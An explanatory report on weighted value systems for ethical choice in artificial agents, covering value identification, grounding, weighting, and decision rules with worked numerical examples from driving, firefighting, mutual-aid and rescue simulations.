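# Weighted value systems for ethical choice in artificial agents

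## What a weighted value system is and how it produces a choice

A weighted value system is a set of values, such as safety, fairness or efficiency, each with a number, called a weight, for how much it counts against the others. Researchers give these systems to artificial agents (programs that choose actions) so that the choices depend on values a person can read and change. In the simplest version, the agent scores every available action on every value, multiplies each score by that value's weight, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. Researchers do much of this work in simulation, where an agent can drive through a model of a city or fight a fire in a model of a building without hurting anyone if the weights are wrong.

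### The vocabulary

Papers in this area use terms differently. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, reviewed 57 articles and found that they often use "value" without defining it. Those that do define it mostly mean an abstract principle that guides behaviour. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, add that a value's exact meaning changes with context and over time. In this report, a *value* is an abstract consideration that guides behaviour and whose exact meaning depends on the setting. Sustainability, for example, means different things for a driver and a forester.

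To calculate with an abstract value such as sustainability, a program needs an *alignment score*, a number that measures how far an action or outcome promotes or harms that value. A car trip that burns a lot of fuel might score −2.0 on sustainability, and one that burns less might score −1.2. The scores are produced by the *grounding*, a rule that defines what each value means in a given setting. For instance, it might define a driver's efficiency as the negative of the travel time.

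Groundings of the same value can conflict. Osman and d'Inverno describe uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday favours. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who only ask for help. That rule did not suit a community that supports older people, who usually ask for help without volunteering, so fairness there came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Asking for help ten times without offering any is therefore unfair under the first grounding but not the second.

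A *weight* is a number stating how much one value counts against the others. Weights usually sum to 1, so 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability makes efficiency count double. A *value system* is the set of values together with the importance that a person or group gives to each; two drivers with those weights reversed share their values but not their value system. A *decision rule* turns the scores and weights into one choice. The usual rule in this work is the *weighted sum*, which for an option $e$ and $m$ values is

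$$\text{total}(e) = w_1 A_1(e) + w_2 A_2(e) + \dots + w_m A_m(e)$$

where each $w$ is a weight and each $A$ an alignment score. Other rules exist, such as ranking the values and looking at the second only when options tie on the first.

### Two routes

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) explains the weighted sum with the example of a driver choosing between two routes to the same destination. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre. Route 2 follows the highway, takes slightly longer and burns much less fuel. Each route has a score for efficiency and a score for sustainability. Both scores are costs, so they are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. Efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability to this driver.

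| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with efficiency doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 |
| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4 |

Route 2 wins, although route 1 is better on efficiency, the value the driver cares about more. (The article's prose names the wrong route as the more efficient one here, but its formula is correct.) Route 1 leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which the double weight raises to 0.6, while route 2 leads by 0.8 on sustainability. Route 2's large advantage on the less important value outweighs its small disadvantage on the more important one. Route 1 would win only if efficiency counted more than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability.

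Dividing the weights 2 and 1 by three makes them sum to 1 and leaves the winner unchanged, but rescaling the scores for one value can change the winner. If someone records travel time in a unit half the size, the efficiency scores become −3.6 and −4.2. With the same routes and weights, the totals are now −9.2 and −9.6, and route 1 wins. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the totals depend on the units of measurement. "Efficiency counts double" therefore applies to efficiency as one particular grounding measures it, and anyone who copies the weights into a model with a different grounding may get a driver that chooses differently.

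For the same reason, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues formally define an agent's value system as the ranking of options that the weights and scores produce. Weights of 2 and 1 rank the two routes the same way as weights of 2.2 and 1, so both sets of weights represent the same value system over these two options.

### From one choice to many steps

A real drive is a series of choices, one at each junction. To study them, researchers build a *simulated environment*, a computer model of states, available actions and their consequences. For driving, the states are road segments, each with an average travel time and fuel consumption, and the actions are the segments a car can enter next. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, here a complete drive from origin to destination. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "at this junction, take the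 highway ramp".

The definitions also apply to trajectories if we assume that a trajectory's score on a value is the sum of the scores of its steps. Fuel clearly works this way. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents the assumption as a simplification, but it seems to cause problems for some values. The uHelp rule about giving and taking depends on a ratio between two totals, which can't be calculated from a single request for help. A designer would have to store each person's history in the state or accept a cruder idea of fairness.

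### Where the approach came from

The aim of weighted value systems comes from machine ethics. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe the field's computational branch as the attempt to make machines behave morally according to a given ethical theory or set of rules. The term "machine ethics" dates from 1987, but by their account most of the field's growth came in the last fifteen years or so.

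The idea that values have priorities comes from social psychology, especially the work of Shalom Schwartz, who proposed that people rank their values by importance and that this ranking guides what they do. Researchers in multi-agent systems, who study programs that interact in a shared environment, later put such rankings into a form that programs could use. An early example was value-based argumentation. Trevor Bench-Capon developed it from the observation that parties to a legal dispute may appeal to different values, or rank the same values differently, without either making a logical error.

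Numerical weights are not standard in that tradition. Morgan and Wyner list only four of their 57 articles under numerical representations of value, and many of the others rank values without measuring the distance between them. Their search terms favoured argumentation, so numerical representations are probably more common in the wider field. Even the idea that an agent should use values in its reasoning was still a proposal in 2023. That year, Montes, Osman and colleagues complained in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* that earlier work had mostly treated values as labels that programmers attach to actions.

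### Explicit values and imitated behaviour

A program can behave well without representing any values. The philosopher James Moor's example, which Zhong and colleagues retell, is a cash machine. It dispenses the right amount because someone programmed it accurately, but nothing in its code represents honesty. Moor called such machines implicit ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and computes with them. Moor writes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Philosophy Now) that it therefore acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics".

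Behaviour learned by imitation falls on the implicit side. A system that watches our driver will learn to take the highway, perhaps very reliably. But it holds no separate quantities for fuel and time, so we can't tell from it whether the driver was saving fuel or avoiding traffic lights. If the driver switches to an electric car, there is no number to change, and someone has to collect new demonstrations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object more generally that people cannot explain behaviour learned this way in terms of ethical principles.

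With an explicit value system the explanation is the arithmetic. The highway won because a lead of 0.8 on sustainability outweighed a doubled lead of 0.3 on efficiency, and a passenger who objects can say which of those numbers is wrong. Adjustment is just as direct. In their simulated firefighting environment, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score each action on two values, professionalism and proximity. Take a fire of intensity 3, with people inside, equipment ready and a firefighter who has not yet gathered information about the scene. These are the scores of three of the available actions, with their totals under three settings of the weight on professionalism (proximity gets the remainder):

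| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 | Total at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gather information | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

An agent that looks one step ahead evacuates at 0.5, contains the fire at 0.7 and gathers information at 0.9. No other action beats these three at any of the settings. Only one number differs between the settings, so anyone can trace how it changes the choice.

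Someone must write an explicit grounding down, and they may get it wrong. Researchers call this error misspecification, meaning that the written rule differs from the value people had in mind. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues consider it frequent, because values depend on context and change over time. Morgan and Wyner found that the limitation authors reported most often was complexity, since comparing many possible outcomes on many values can take longer than a working system has. The second most common limitation was poor generalisability. Designers build a framework for one application, or describe it in the abstract and leave realistic testing to later work.

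A value system can also be only partly explicit. In the 2026 system that learns drivers' value systems, the weights are plain numbers, but neural networks produce the alignment scores. A user can see that efficiency has a weight of 2/3 but not why a given street scored badly on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider replacing the weights with a neural network too, and note that this could capture more complicated preferences but would seriously harm interpretability.

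### The ethics inside the arithmetic

Adding up scores commits the designer to a kind of moral theory. Most such models are consequentialist, meaning they evaluate an action by its outcomes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that consequentialism is "by far" the leading approach in work on value-aware agents. They classify their own model as a pluralistic form of utilitarianism, in which each value is a different source of good and its weight sets how much it contributes. They do not claim that people think this way, and they cite psychological work that describes moral judgement as mostly fast intuition. They only hypothesise that a weighted model can reproduce the results of human deliberation precisely enough.

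The two main rival theories are deontology and virtue ethics. In deontology, an action is right when it conforms to the moral rules or duties that apply to the situation. Virtue ethics starts from character, and the right action is what a person with virtues such as justice or courage would do.

Osman and d'Inverno reply that their framework is not tied to outcomes, because a grounding can apply to the action itself and record, for example, that lying is never acceptable. That is true of the scoring, but once the scores go into a weighted sum, "never" becomes a large negative number that a large enough gain elsewhere can cancel. Such compensation is harmless when weighing fuel against minutes, but it is a serious problem for rights, which Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes as claims that resist aggregation and mark out things one may not do to a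 person whatever the total. He doubts that designers can robustly guarantee respect for rights in an agent whose learning and decisions consist mainly of optimisation. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition has to put it outside the sum, as a constraint on which actions the agent may consider.

### Did it follow its values, and were they any good?

When the firefighter with a weight of 0.9 on professionalism repeatedly chooses the best next step, it first gathers information. It then contains the fire for three steps, until the fire is out, and only then starts to evacuate the people inside.

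The agent took the action with the highest weighted total at every step, so it showed perfect *fidelity*, the degree to which an agent's behaviour matches the value system it was given. *Ethical acceptability* is whether a choice is morally permissible by a standard that does not depend on the agent's own weights. Most people would still want to know why the occupants had to wait. Whether the choice was acceptable may also depend on facts missing from the simulation, since the environment's published rules include no way for waiting occupants to come to harm, while a real building has many. An agent can also act acceptably without fidelity. If the same agent, with the same weights, had evacuated everyone first, it would have failed a test of fidelity but probably earned some praise.

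An evaluator can test fidelity by calculation from the weights, the scores and a record of behaviour. Testing acceptability requires a moral standard from outside that material. Gabriel makes nearly the same distinction when he divides alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, into a technical part (how to encode values so that an agent reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to encode).

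Some of the technical literature blurs the distinction between following a value system faithfully and acting ethically. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat value-based decision making as a special case of ethical deliberation in which the ethical decisions are those that align with a certain value system. Under that definition, a faithful agent is ethical whatever its weights are, even if it reproduces a reckless driver's value system and drives recklessly. The definition is convenient for building systems, but it is incomplete. Gabriel argues that what people do and believe is a matter of fact, and that people can be mistaken, so learning from their choices cannot by itself make a system ethical.

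The tests are not independent, even when they are kept apart. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, warns that separating technical from normative work is convenient for narrowing a paper's scope but hides how the two interact. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like afterwards, because the building method may favour some values over others. For example, an agent trained to maximise a total suits a morality of maximising totals but fits badly with one based on rights. A team that chooses the weighted sum because its fidelity is easy to check therefore makes some moral standards harder for the agent to meet.

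## Choosing the values and defining how each is measured

Designers have to choose the values and decide how to measure each one before they can set any weights. Weights cannot correct mistakes in these choices, because a weight only changes how much an existing score counts. If no value covers noise, for example, no weighting will make a delivery drone avoid bedroom windows because of the noise it makes.

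Researchers call the first step *value identification*. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes it as finding the moral values that are relevant in a context. In traffic planning, for example, security is relevant but tradition is not. A designer can take the values from an existing theory or from the people the agent will affect.

### Lists from theory

The values usually come from Schwartz's theory. Schwartz (2022) derives ten broad values, each with its own goal, from three requirements of human life: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating with others, and keeping groups alive and well.

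| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
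| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, in roughly the order of the table, with the last row next to the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one act can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, with openness to change opposing conservation and self-enhancement opposing self-transcendence.

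A designer can use the circle to predict how alignment scores will vary across many simulated runs. Benevolence and universalism should mostly rise and fall together, while power should fall as universalism rises. If power and universalism keep rising together, either the environment is unusual or one of the groundings is wrong.

*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) supports the theory with findings from 82 countries. Individuals differed a lot in their priorities, but the average priorities of most societal groups followed a similar order. This suggests that a weighted value system can use one list of values for everybody and represent the differences between people in the weights.

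Schwartz notes that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times. But an agent that uses a weighted sum with fixed weights makes the same choice whenever it faces the same options. To alternate between values as people do, it needs a record of its past actions and scores that depend on that record.

Schwartz also set out to describe what motivates people, which is a wider subject than morality. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) points out that some of his values, such as power, are not moral values, and that some moral values may be missing because the surveys were not designed to find them. An agent that weights his ten values equally gives power a tenth of the total weight without a moral argument for doing so.

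Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped to develop, is narrower than Schwartz's list. Its five domains are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Boissier and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Voas that matches these domains to the social values on Schwartz's list, pairing care with benevolence and authority with tradition. None of the five corresponds to stimulation or achievement. Boissier and colleagues also report the criticism that researchers using such methods ask people about domains without defining them, which risks repeating and amplifying people's existing prejudices.

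Professions have lists of their own. Medical ethics has four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing harm), autonomy (respecting patients' decisions) and justice (distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly). Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, used them with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The three doctors in one discussion agreed that, at their hospital at least, justice came first, then non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. A professional list has an authority that a psychologist's list lacks, because doctors are already expected to follow it. But the four principles weren't enough, and in discussion the doctors added cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

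### Lists from the people affected

Those three additions are the reason to ask people which values they hold. Osman and d'Inverno don't treat any theory's list of values as definitive, because new technologies and uses keep producing new values. They also report that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia held quite different values, a difference that a universal list would have hidden.

Asking people directly for their values is difficult because, as Schwartz observes, people are rarely aware of their values until an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish. A blank form with the question "What are your values?" doesn't present such a conflict. In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) therefore used opinions that people had written while making a difficult choice. Dutch citizens had chosen from a set of policy options,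 within the government's constraints, and could explain their choices. One who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again during the Covid-19 pandemic wrote that loneliness was a bigger killer than the virus.

The Covid-19 collection held about 60,000 opinions, too many for anyone to read. The Axies method uses a language model to turn each opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that opinions with similar content get similar numbers. The program repeatedly shows an annotator the opinion least like both the opinions the group has already seen and the values that annotator has already written down. Each annotator builds a private list of values with keywords. The group then merges these lists and agrees on a defining goal for each value. "Mental health", for example, had the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress.

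Two groups of three annotators listed values for two contexts, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers then compared these lists with Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues found the new values more specific to their context and more suitable for labelling opinions. They also concluded that the lists did not depend on who applied the method, but two groups per context is little evidence for that.

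The practical advantage is in setting the weights. A resident can probably say whether she would give up some landscape for energy independence. It would be much stranger to ask her whether she prefers security to self-direction, and her answer would be of little use to an energy planner.

However, a list built from opinions contains only what participants wrote down, so it leaves out people who did not take part and those who could not, such as future residents. Values from one context are also hard to compare with values from another. A reasonable compromise is to elicit the list, then check it against Schwartz's circle and ask whether each missing value is irrelevant or was left out because nobody who cares about it took part.

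### A missing value

A missing value is hard to notice from the agent's totals. They include only the listed values, so an option can score very well while harming something that isn't on the list.

de Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, built a simulation in which this happens to a whole society. Agents meet needs, such as energy, by choosing technologies that are acceptable under the society's values. Using a technology can cause a moral problem, whose severity runs from 0 to 10. If the society holds a relevant value, its members can notice the problem early. Without one, the problem goes unperceived until it grows past a threshold and becomes undeniable.

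In their example, a society that values safety and reliability rejects nuclear power and burns coal. It does not yet value sustainability, so the environmental damage builds up unnoticed. When the damage crosses the threshold, sustainability emerges as a value, coal becomes less acceptable, and the society may switch to nuclear power or invent wind turbines. The turbines may then spoil views and make noise, and the process can start again.

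The society can also lose a value, because its members forget it if the related problems have not occurred for some time. The modellers set the speed of forgetting with a "value memory" between 0 and 100. When the memory was below about 20, the society discovered most problems only through their severity. It often discovered them through values it already held when the memory was higher, and the total severity was lower.

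The model assumes that a society needs the right value to recognise a problem early, so the result partly follows from how de Wildt and van de Poel built it. They present the model as a way to explore a theory and leave its empirical accuracy to further research. The forgetting mechanism still suggests a risk for designers. When a value prevents problems, there are none left to show why it is needed, so a designer may delete it. If "patient privacy" never changes a decision in a hundred test runs, it may be redundant, or the tests may not have included any incentive to breach privacy.

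To find a missing value in a simulation, a tester has to record things the agent does not score, such as requests it refused, minutes people waited, and litres of water it used. If one of these steadily gets worse while the weighted total rises, the list is probably missing a value.

### Overlapping values

A list can also be too long if two of its values measure the same thing. For the driver whose efficiency counts double, the highway won with −5.4 against −5.6 for the city centre. If the designer adds punctuality with a weight of 1 and also measures it by travel time, it gets the same scores as efficiency, −1.8 for the city centre and −2.1 for the highway. The totals become −7.4 for the city centre and −7.5 for the highway, so the city centre now wins. Time now matters three times as much as fuel, although nobody decided that it should.

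Even respected lists of values can lead to *double counting*, where the same effect is scored under more than one value. At Hospital del Mar, beneficence includes preventing harm, which is close to non-maleficence. An effective painkiller would plausibly score on beneficence, pain control and quality of life. With seven equally weighted values, pain relief could then influence three sevenths of the total. Schwartz's ten values overlap by design, since neighbours on his circle share part of their motivation, and he puts conformity and tradition in a single wedge because they have the same broad goal. ValuePlanner, a system for language-model agents, uses seven of the ten.

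In a simulation, two values that double count the same thing have scores that rise and fall together. The tester can delete one value, add its weight to the other and see whether any of the agent's choices change. If none do, the two values were effectively the same, at least in that environment.

If the fastest road on a map always burns the least fuel, efficiency and sustainability are perfectly correlated, and a designer could merge them without changing any trip. But if a slower road that burns less fuel opens, the merged value cannot represent the choice between speed and lower fuel use. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that different values can lead to the same behaviour, which is one reason values are hard to identify. Before merging two correlated values, a designer should try to construct a situation in which the two favour different actions. If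 such a situation could plausibly occur, the designer should keep both values and choose weights that allow for their overlap.

### From an abstract value to a checkable property

After choosing the values, the designer has to ground each one, which means writing the rule that will score it. Osman and d'Inverno offer the most detailed procedure for grounding values by hand (other researchers learn groundings from data). They use a *value taxonomy*, a diagram that runs from an abstract concept at the top to properties a computer can check at the bottom. They developed it around uHelp, the mutual-aid app.

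The designer starts with the abstract value, here fairness, and asks what it means to the people concerned. For uHelp, the answers fall under reciprocity, which means balanced give and take, and fair treatment, which covers a balanced division of labour and fitting rewards for demanding tasks. Each arrow in the diagram leads from a general concept to a more specific one. A concept can sit under several others, as equal treatment does under social justice and equality.

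The properties are at the bottom of the diagram. Balanced give and take has two candidate properties. One compares a member's requests with the help that member offered, and the other compares them with the times others chose that member to help. Balanced division of labour has one property, which checks whether tasks are split evenly enough among volunteers. Fitting reward stays in the diagram as a reminder, but it can't affect any score until someone writes a property for it.

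Give and take can be measured by how often others choose a member to help or by how often the member offers. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app first counts only the times others chose a member. Some people volunteer repeatedly but are never picked, so the app stops them from asking for help, as if they were freeloaders. Counting offers fixes this. In a simulation, the fault would appear as a group of willing members whose requests the app always blocks, and a designer who looked only at the average fairness score could easily miss them.

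Next, each concept and property gets an importance, for which Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (utmost importance). Stakeholders rarely want to rate every node of a diagram, so an algorithm calculates the missing importances by requiring each concept's importance to equal the average of those directly below it. For example, if fairness has an importance of 0.6 and the two nodes below it are reciprocity, at 0.8, and fair treatment, then fair treatment must have 0.4. The rule can also require values that are off the scale. If fairness had 0.9 and reciprocity 0.2, fair treatment would need 1.6, and the published pseudocode has no check for that.

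Every community uses the same diagram but rates the importance of each property for its own context, giving 0 to those that do not apply. The community that supports older people gives both give-and-take properties 0 and the division of labour 0.9. In a later stage of the example, the single parents give requests-against-offers 0.8 and the division of labour 0.7, because they have come to like the newer idea as well.

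Osman and d'Inverno say that the concepts above the one rated 0.9 inherit that rating. This is true only if the average leaves out branches rated 0. If reciprocity is included as a 0, fairness is rated 0.45 instead of 0.9, merely because the diagram contains a concept that this community does not use.

Finally, the program measures how well behaviour satisfies each property, multiplies each result by the property's importance and averages the products. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, a community satisfies the give-and-take property to degree 0.5 and the division of labour to degree 0.9, with importances of 1 and 0.5:

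$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{2} = 0.475$$

This is the community's alignment score for fairness. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score 0.75 rather than 1, because the formula divides by the number of properties. Adding a third property with an importance of 0.1, which the community satisfies completely, would lower its score to 0.35. Dividing by the sum of the importances avoids these problems and gives 0.63 for the original example. The choice of divisor matters when comparing two communities, but not when an agent compares two policies under one fixed taxonomy.

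Osman and d'Inverno also suggest multiplying each property by the number of paths that lead to it from the top of the diagram, so equal treatment, which has two parents, would count twice. This has some merit because a property that serves two values may well matter more, but the number of paths depends on how somebody drew the diagram. Suppose equal treatment and speed of help are equally important. Policy A satisfies them to degrees 0.9 and 0.3, and policy B to degrees 0.5 and 0.8. If each property counts once, B wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If equal treatment counts twice, A wins by 1.05 to 0.90, and its score exceeds the top of the scale. A tester can check for this fault by redrawing the diagram with the same properties and seeing whether the agent's choices change.

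### The mutual-aid case in numbers

Errors can occur when engineers turn the concepts that stakeholders discuss into formal properties, and uHelp's taxonomy contains an example. It describes fairness for the single parents as not asking for more help than one gives. However, the printed property requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be *greater* than 1, and the satisfaction formula rises with that ratio. If the maximum ratio is 10, a member who asks ten times and offers once gets the top score of 1, while a member who offers ten times and asks once gets −0.9. An agent that maximised this version of fairness would reward the greedy members whom the parents wanted to keep out.

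If the fairness formula is reversed, the error looks like success in a simulation because the score rises as agents make fewer offers and more requests. Testing a few obvious cases by hand, such as whether a volunteer scores higher than a freeloader, catches the error faster than training does.

A simple score that treats too much asking and too much giving alike is

$$\text{give and take} = 1 - \frac{|\text{asked} - \text{given}|}{\text{asked} + \text{given}}$$

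where both quantities are hours. Someone who asks for 4 hours and gives 4 scores 1. Someone who asks for 6 and gives 2 scores 0.5. An older person who asks for 6 hours and gives none scores 1 − 6/6 = 0, the lowest possible score.

Now let fairness mean equal workloads among volunteers. Measure the imbalance as the share of all hours that would have to move from one volunteer to another to even things out, and tolerate an imbalance of up to 0.2. Following the shape of Osman and d'Inverno's formula, the score falls from 1 at perfect balance to 0 at the tolerance, and then to −1 at the worst possible split. Here is the same older person, with three volunteers sharing her 6 hours in different ways:

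| Hours given by the volunteers | Her give-and-take score | Imbalance | Equal-workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0 | 2/3 | −1 |

The situation in the first row gets the worst score under one definition of fairness and the best under the other. Under give and take, each volunteer scores 0, as she does, because each gave 2 hours and asked for none. The score stays at 0 when one volunteer does all the work, so an agent using that definition has no reason to prevent this.

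In the last row, two of the volunteers neither asked for help nor gave any, so their give-and-take score is 0 divided by 0. The programmer has to decide what value to use instead. Using 1, on the grounds that nothing unfair happened, creates another problem if the program counts only requests that the agent granted. The agent could then get a perfect fairness score by refusing every request. Everyone would have 0 hours asked and 0 given, and so score 1, while the older person went without help.

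The equal-workload definition does not measure whether anyone helped the older person, since three volunteers who each give 0 hours also have equal workloads. The list needs another value, such as benevolence, to cover that.

### Scoring what an agent leaves undone

People blame each other for omissions as well as for actions, and a score attached only to actions misses this. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, define each value by two *judgement functions*. The first scores how praiseworthy it is to perform an action, the second how praiseworthy it is not to perform it, both between −1 and 1. Abia Alonso and colleagues write them as

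$$v^{+}(a, c) \in [-1, 1], \qquad v^{-}(a, c) \in [-1, 1]$$

for an action $a$ in a context $c$. At a traffic accident, benevolence gives helping a score of 1 and not helping a score of −1.

A designer can separate a duty from a good deed beyond duty by giving each action two scores, one for doing it and one for skipping it. Serramia and colleagues use a game in which agents walk between two points and find garbage in their way, which they can kick aside or carry to a bin. They distinguish clearing garbage that blocks one's path from clearing all the garbage one can see. A designer might score the first at 0.8 if done and −0.5 if skipped, and the second at 1 if done and 0 if skipped, so that clearing all the visible garbage is admirable but an agent that doesn't do so is not at fault.

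Serramia and colleagues use these scores to choose norms. An obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip. A permission promotes the value as long as the action is good to perform, and a prohibition promotes it if the action is bad to perform and good to skip.

The omission score can decide a choice. Suppose a driver who gives benevolence a weight of 0.4 and punctuality a weight of 0.6 comes across an accident. Stopping scores −1 on punctuality and driving on scores 0. If the designer uses both judgement functions for benevolence, stopping totals 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and driving on totals −0.4, so the driver stops. If the designer leaves out the omission score, driving on totals 0 and the driver doesn't stop.

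Such a choice depends on the gap between the two scores. A value that runs from −1 to 1 has a gap of 2, twice that of a value that runs from 0 to 1. If a designer fills in omission scores for some values and forgets the others, the first group gains influence without any change in the weights. If benevolence is in that group, the agent would seem to favor it in simulation more than its weight suggests, and a tester might spend days adjusting the weight when the fault is in the scores.

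### One name, two meanings

Groundings also go wrong when people use the same word for a value but disagree about what it means. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which many people associate with gun control and others with being able to defend themselves with a gun. Two residents who both give security a weight of 0.8 might still want opposite things, with one scoring a permit for gun ownership at −1 and the other at 1.

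If an agent takes its weights from a questionnaire and its grounding from an engineer, it will behave the same way for both residents, and one of them will find it wrong on every decision about guns. In a simulation, this fault appears as split feedback among people with the same weights. Merging people's interpretations is a separate problem, and averaging the two scores doesn't solve it, because the result is 0 and security stops influencing the decision.

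Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest treating the two meanings as two values, public security and personal security. Supporters of gun control then put more weight on the first and gun owners on the second, so everyone can see their disagreement in the weights. However, this makes the list of values longer and adds overlap, because a fall in violent crime would improve both scores and count twice. It makes sense to split a value only where its meanings lead to different actions. In traffic, as Abia Alonso and colleagues note, almost everyone links security to the probability of an accident, so one value is enough.

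### Values that change

Psychologists find personal values fairly stable. *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* (Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies suggest people typically form their values before adulthood and change them only in a serious crisis or after an event such as moving abroad. Groundings can change much faster, as they did when uHelp reached a second community.

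Melnyk and colleagues list five types of value change, which they take from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Each calls for a repair to a different part of a weighted value system:

| What changes | Example | Part to update |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in the 1980s | The list |
| The concept gets a new meaning | Fairness as equal workloads | The middle of the taxonomy |
| Priorities shift | Safety over freedom in a pandemic | The weights |
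| A value becomes relevant or irrelevant to a design | Give and take in an app for older people | The importance for that context |
| The translation into requirements changes | Counting offers of help instead of times chosen | The property |

Only one of the five is a change of weights. An agent that keeps relearning its weights from recent behaviour, while its list and groundings stay fixed, will misread the other four. For instance, if older people join a community of single parents and everyone there is content to help them, the agent sees members tolerating low give-and-take scores and may conclude that they no longer care about fairness. A tester can reproduce this by changing only the population halfway through a run. If the estimated weight on fairness falls sharply while the simulated members report that things are fair, the grounding is out of date.

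The right speed of adaptation is less clear. In De Wildt and van de Poel's simulation, a society could respond to a problem by raising the importance of a value temporarily or permanently, or by inventing a better technology. They ran the model 7,168 times with different settings, including some in which the society's needs changed abruptly. The total severity of moral problems over a run averaged about 600,000 on the model's scale. The worst runs, above 850,000, mostly combined large changes in needs with low openness to change, the setting that governs how fast a society revises its values and finds new technologies. Together with the result on forgetting, this suggests that a system should add and revise values readily but delete them slowly.

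## Rules for combining values into one decision

Two agents with the same values, groundings and weights can act differently if their designers chose different decision rules. The rules differ mainly in *compensation*, meaning whether a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another.

### One rescue under four rules

Suppose a robot directs a rescue crew at a damaged building where a person is trapped. It scores three options on care for the trapped person and on safety for the crew, and higher is better on both.

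| Option | Care | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: send the crew in at once | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: prop up the entrance first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: wait for an engineer | 0.2 | 0.9 |

**Weighted sum.** If care has weight $w$ and safety has the rest, the totals are

$$A = 0.2 + 0.7w \qquad B = 0.5 \qquad C = 0.9 - 0.7w$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A wins with 0.62, ahead of B with 0.50 and C with 0.48. With the weights reversed, C wins. B never wins because its total is 0.5 whatever the weights are, while the totals of A and C always add up to 1.1, so the higher of the two is at least 0.55.

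Yet B is a reasonable option because it is on the Pareto front, which means that no other option does better on one value without doing worse on another. A weighted sum never selects B because B lies slightly below the straight line between A and C. A designer who wants the robot to take the middle course therefore cannot get it by adjusting the weights. If B scored 0.56 on both values, it could win, but only for care weights between about 0.49 and 0.51.

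A weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain in one value can make up for any loss in another, at a constant rate. With weights of 0.6 for care and 0.4 for safety, a gain of 0.2 in care always makes up for a loss of 0.3 in safety, whether the crew started out quite safe or in mortal danger. Self-driving cars commonly use such a sum to choose their paths. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risk.

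**Strict ranking.** Here the top value decides and lower values only break ties. Option $e$ beats option $f$ if

$$A_1(e) > A_1(f), \quad \text{or} \quad A_1(e) = A_1(f) \ \text{and} \ A_2(e) > A_2(f)$$

This rule is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way. Option A wins if care is ranked first, and option C wins if safety is. No gain in a lower-ranked value can make up for any loss in a higher-ranked one, so with safety first, an option that scored 0.91 on safety and 0 on care would beat C.

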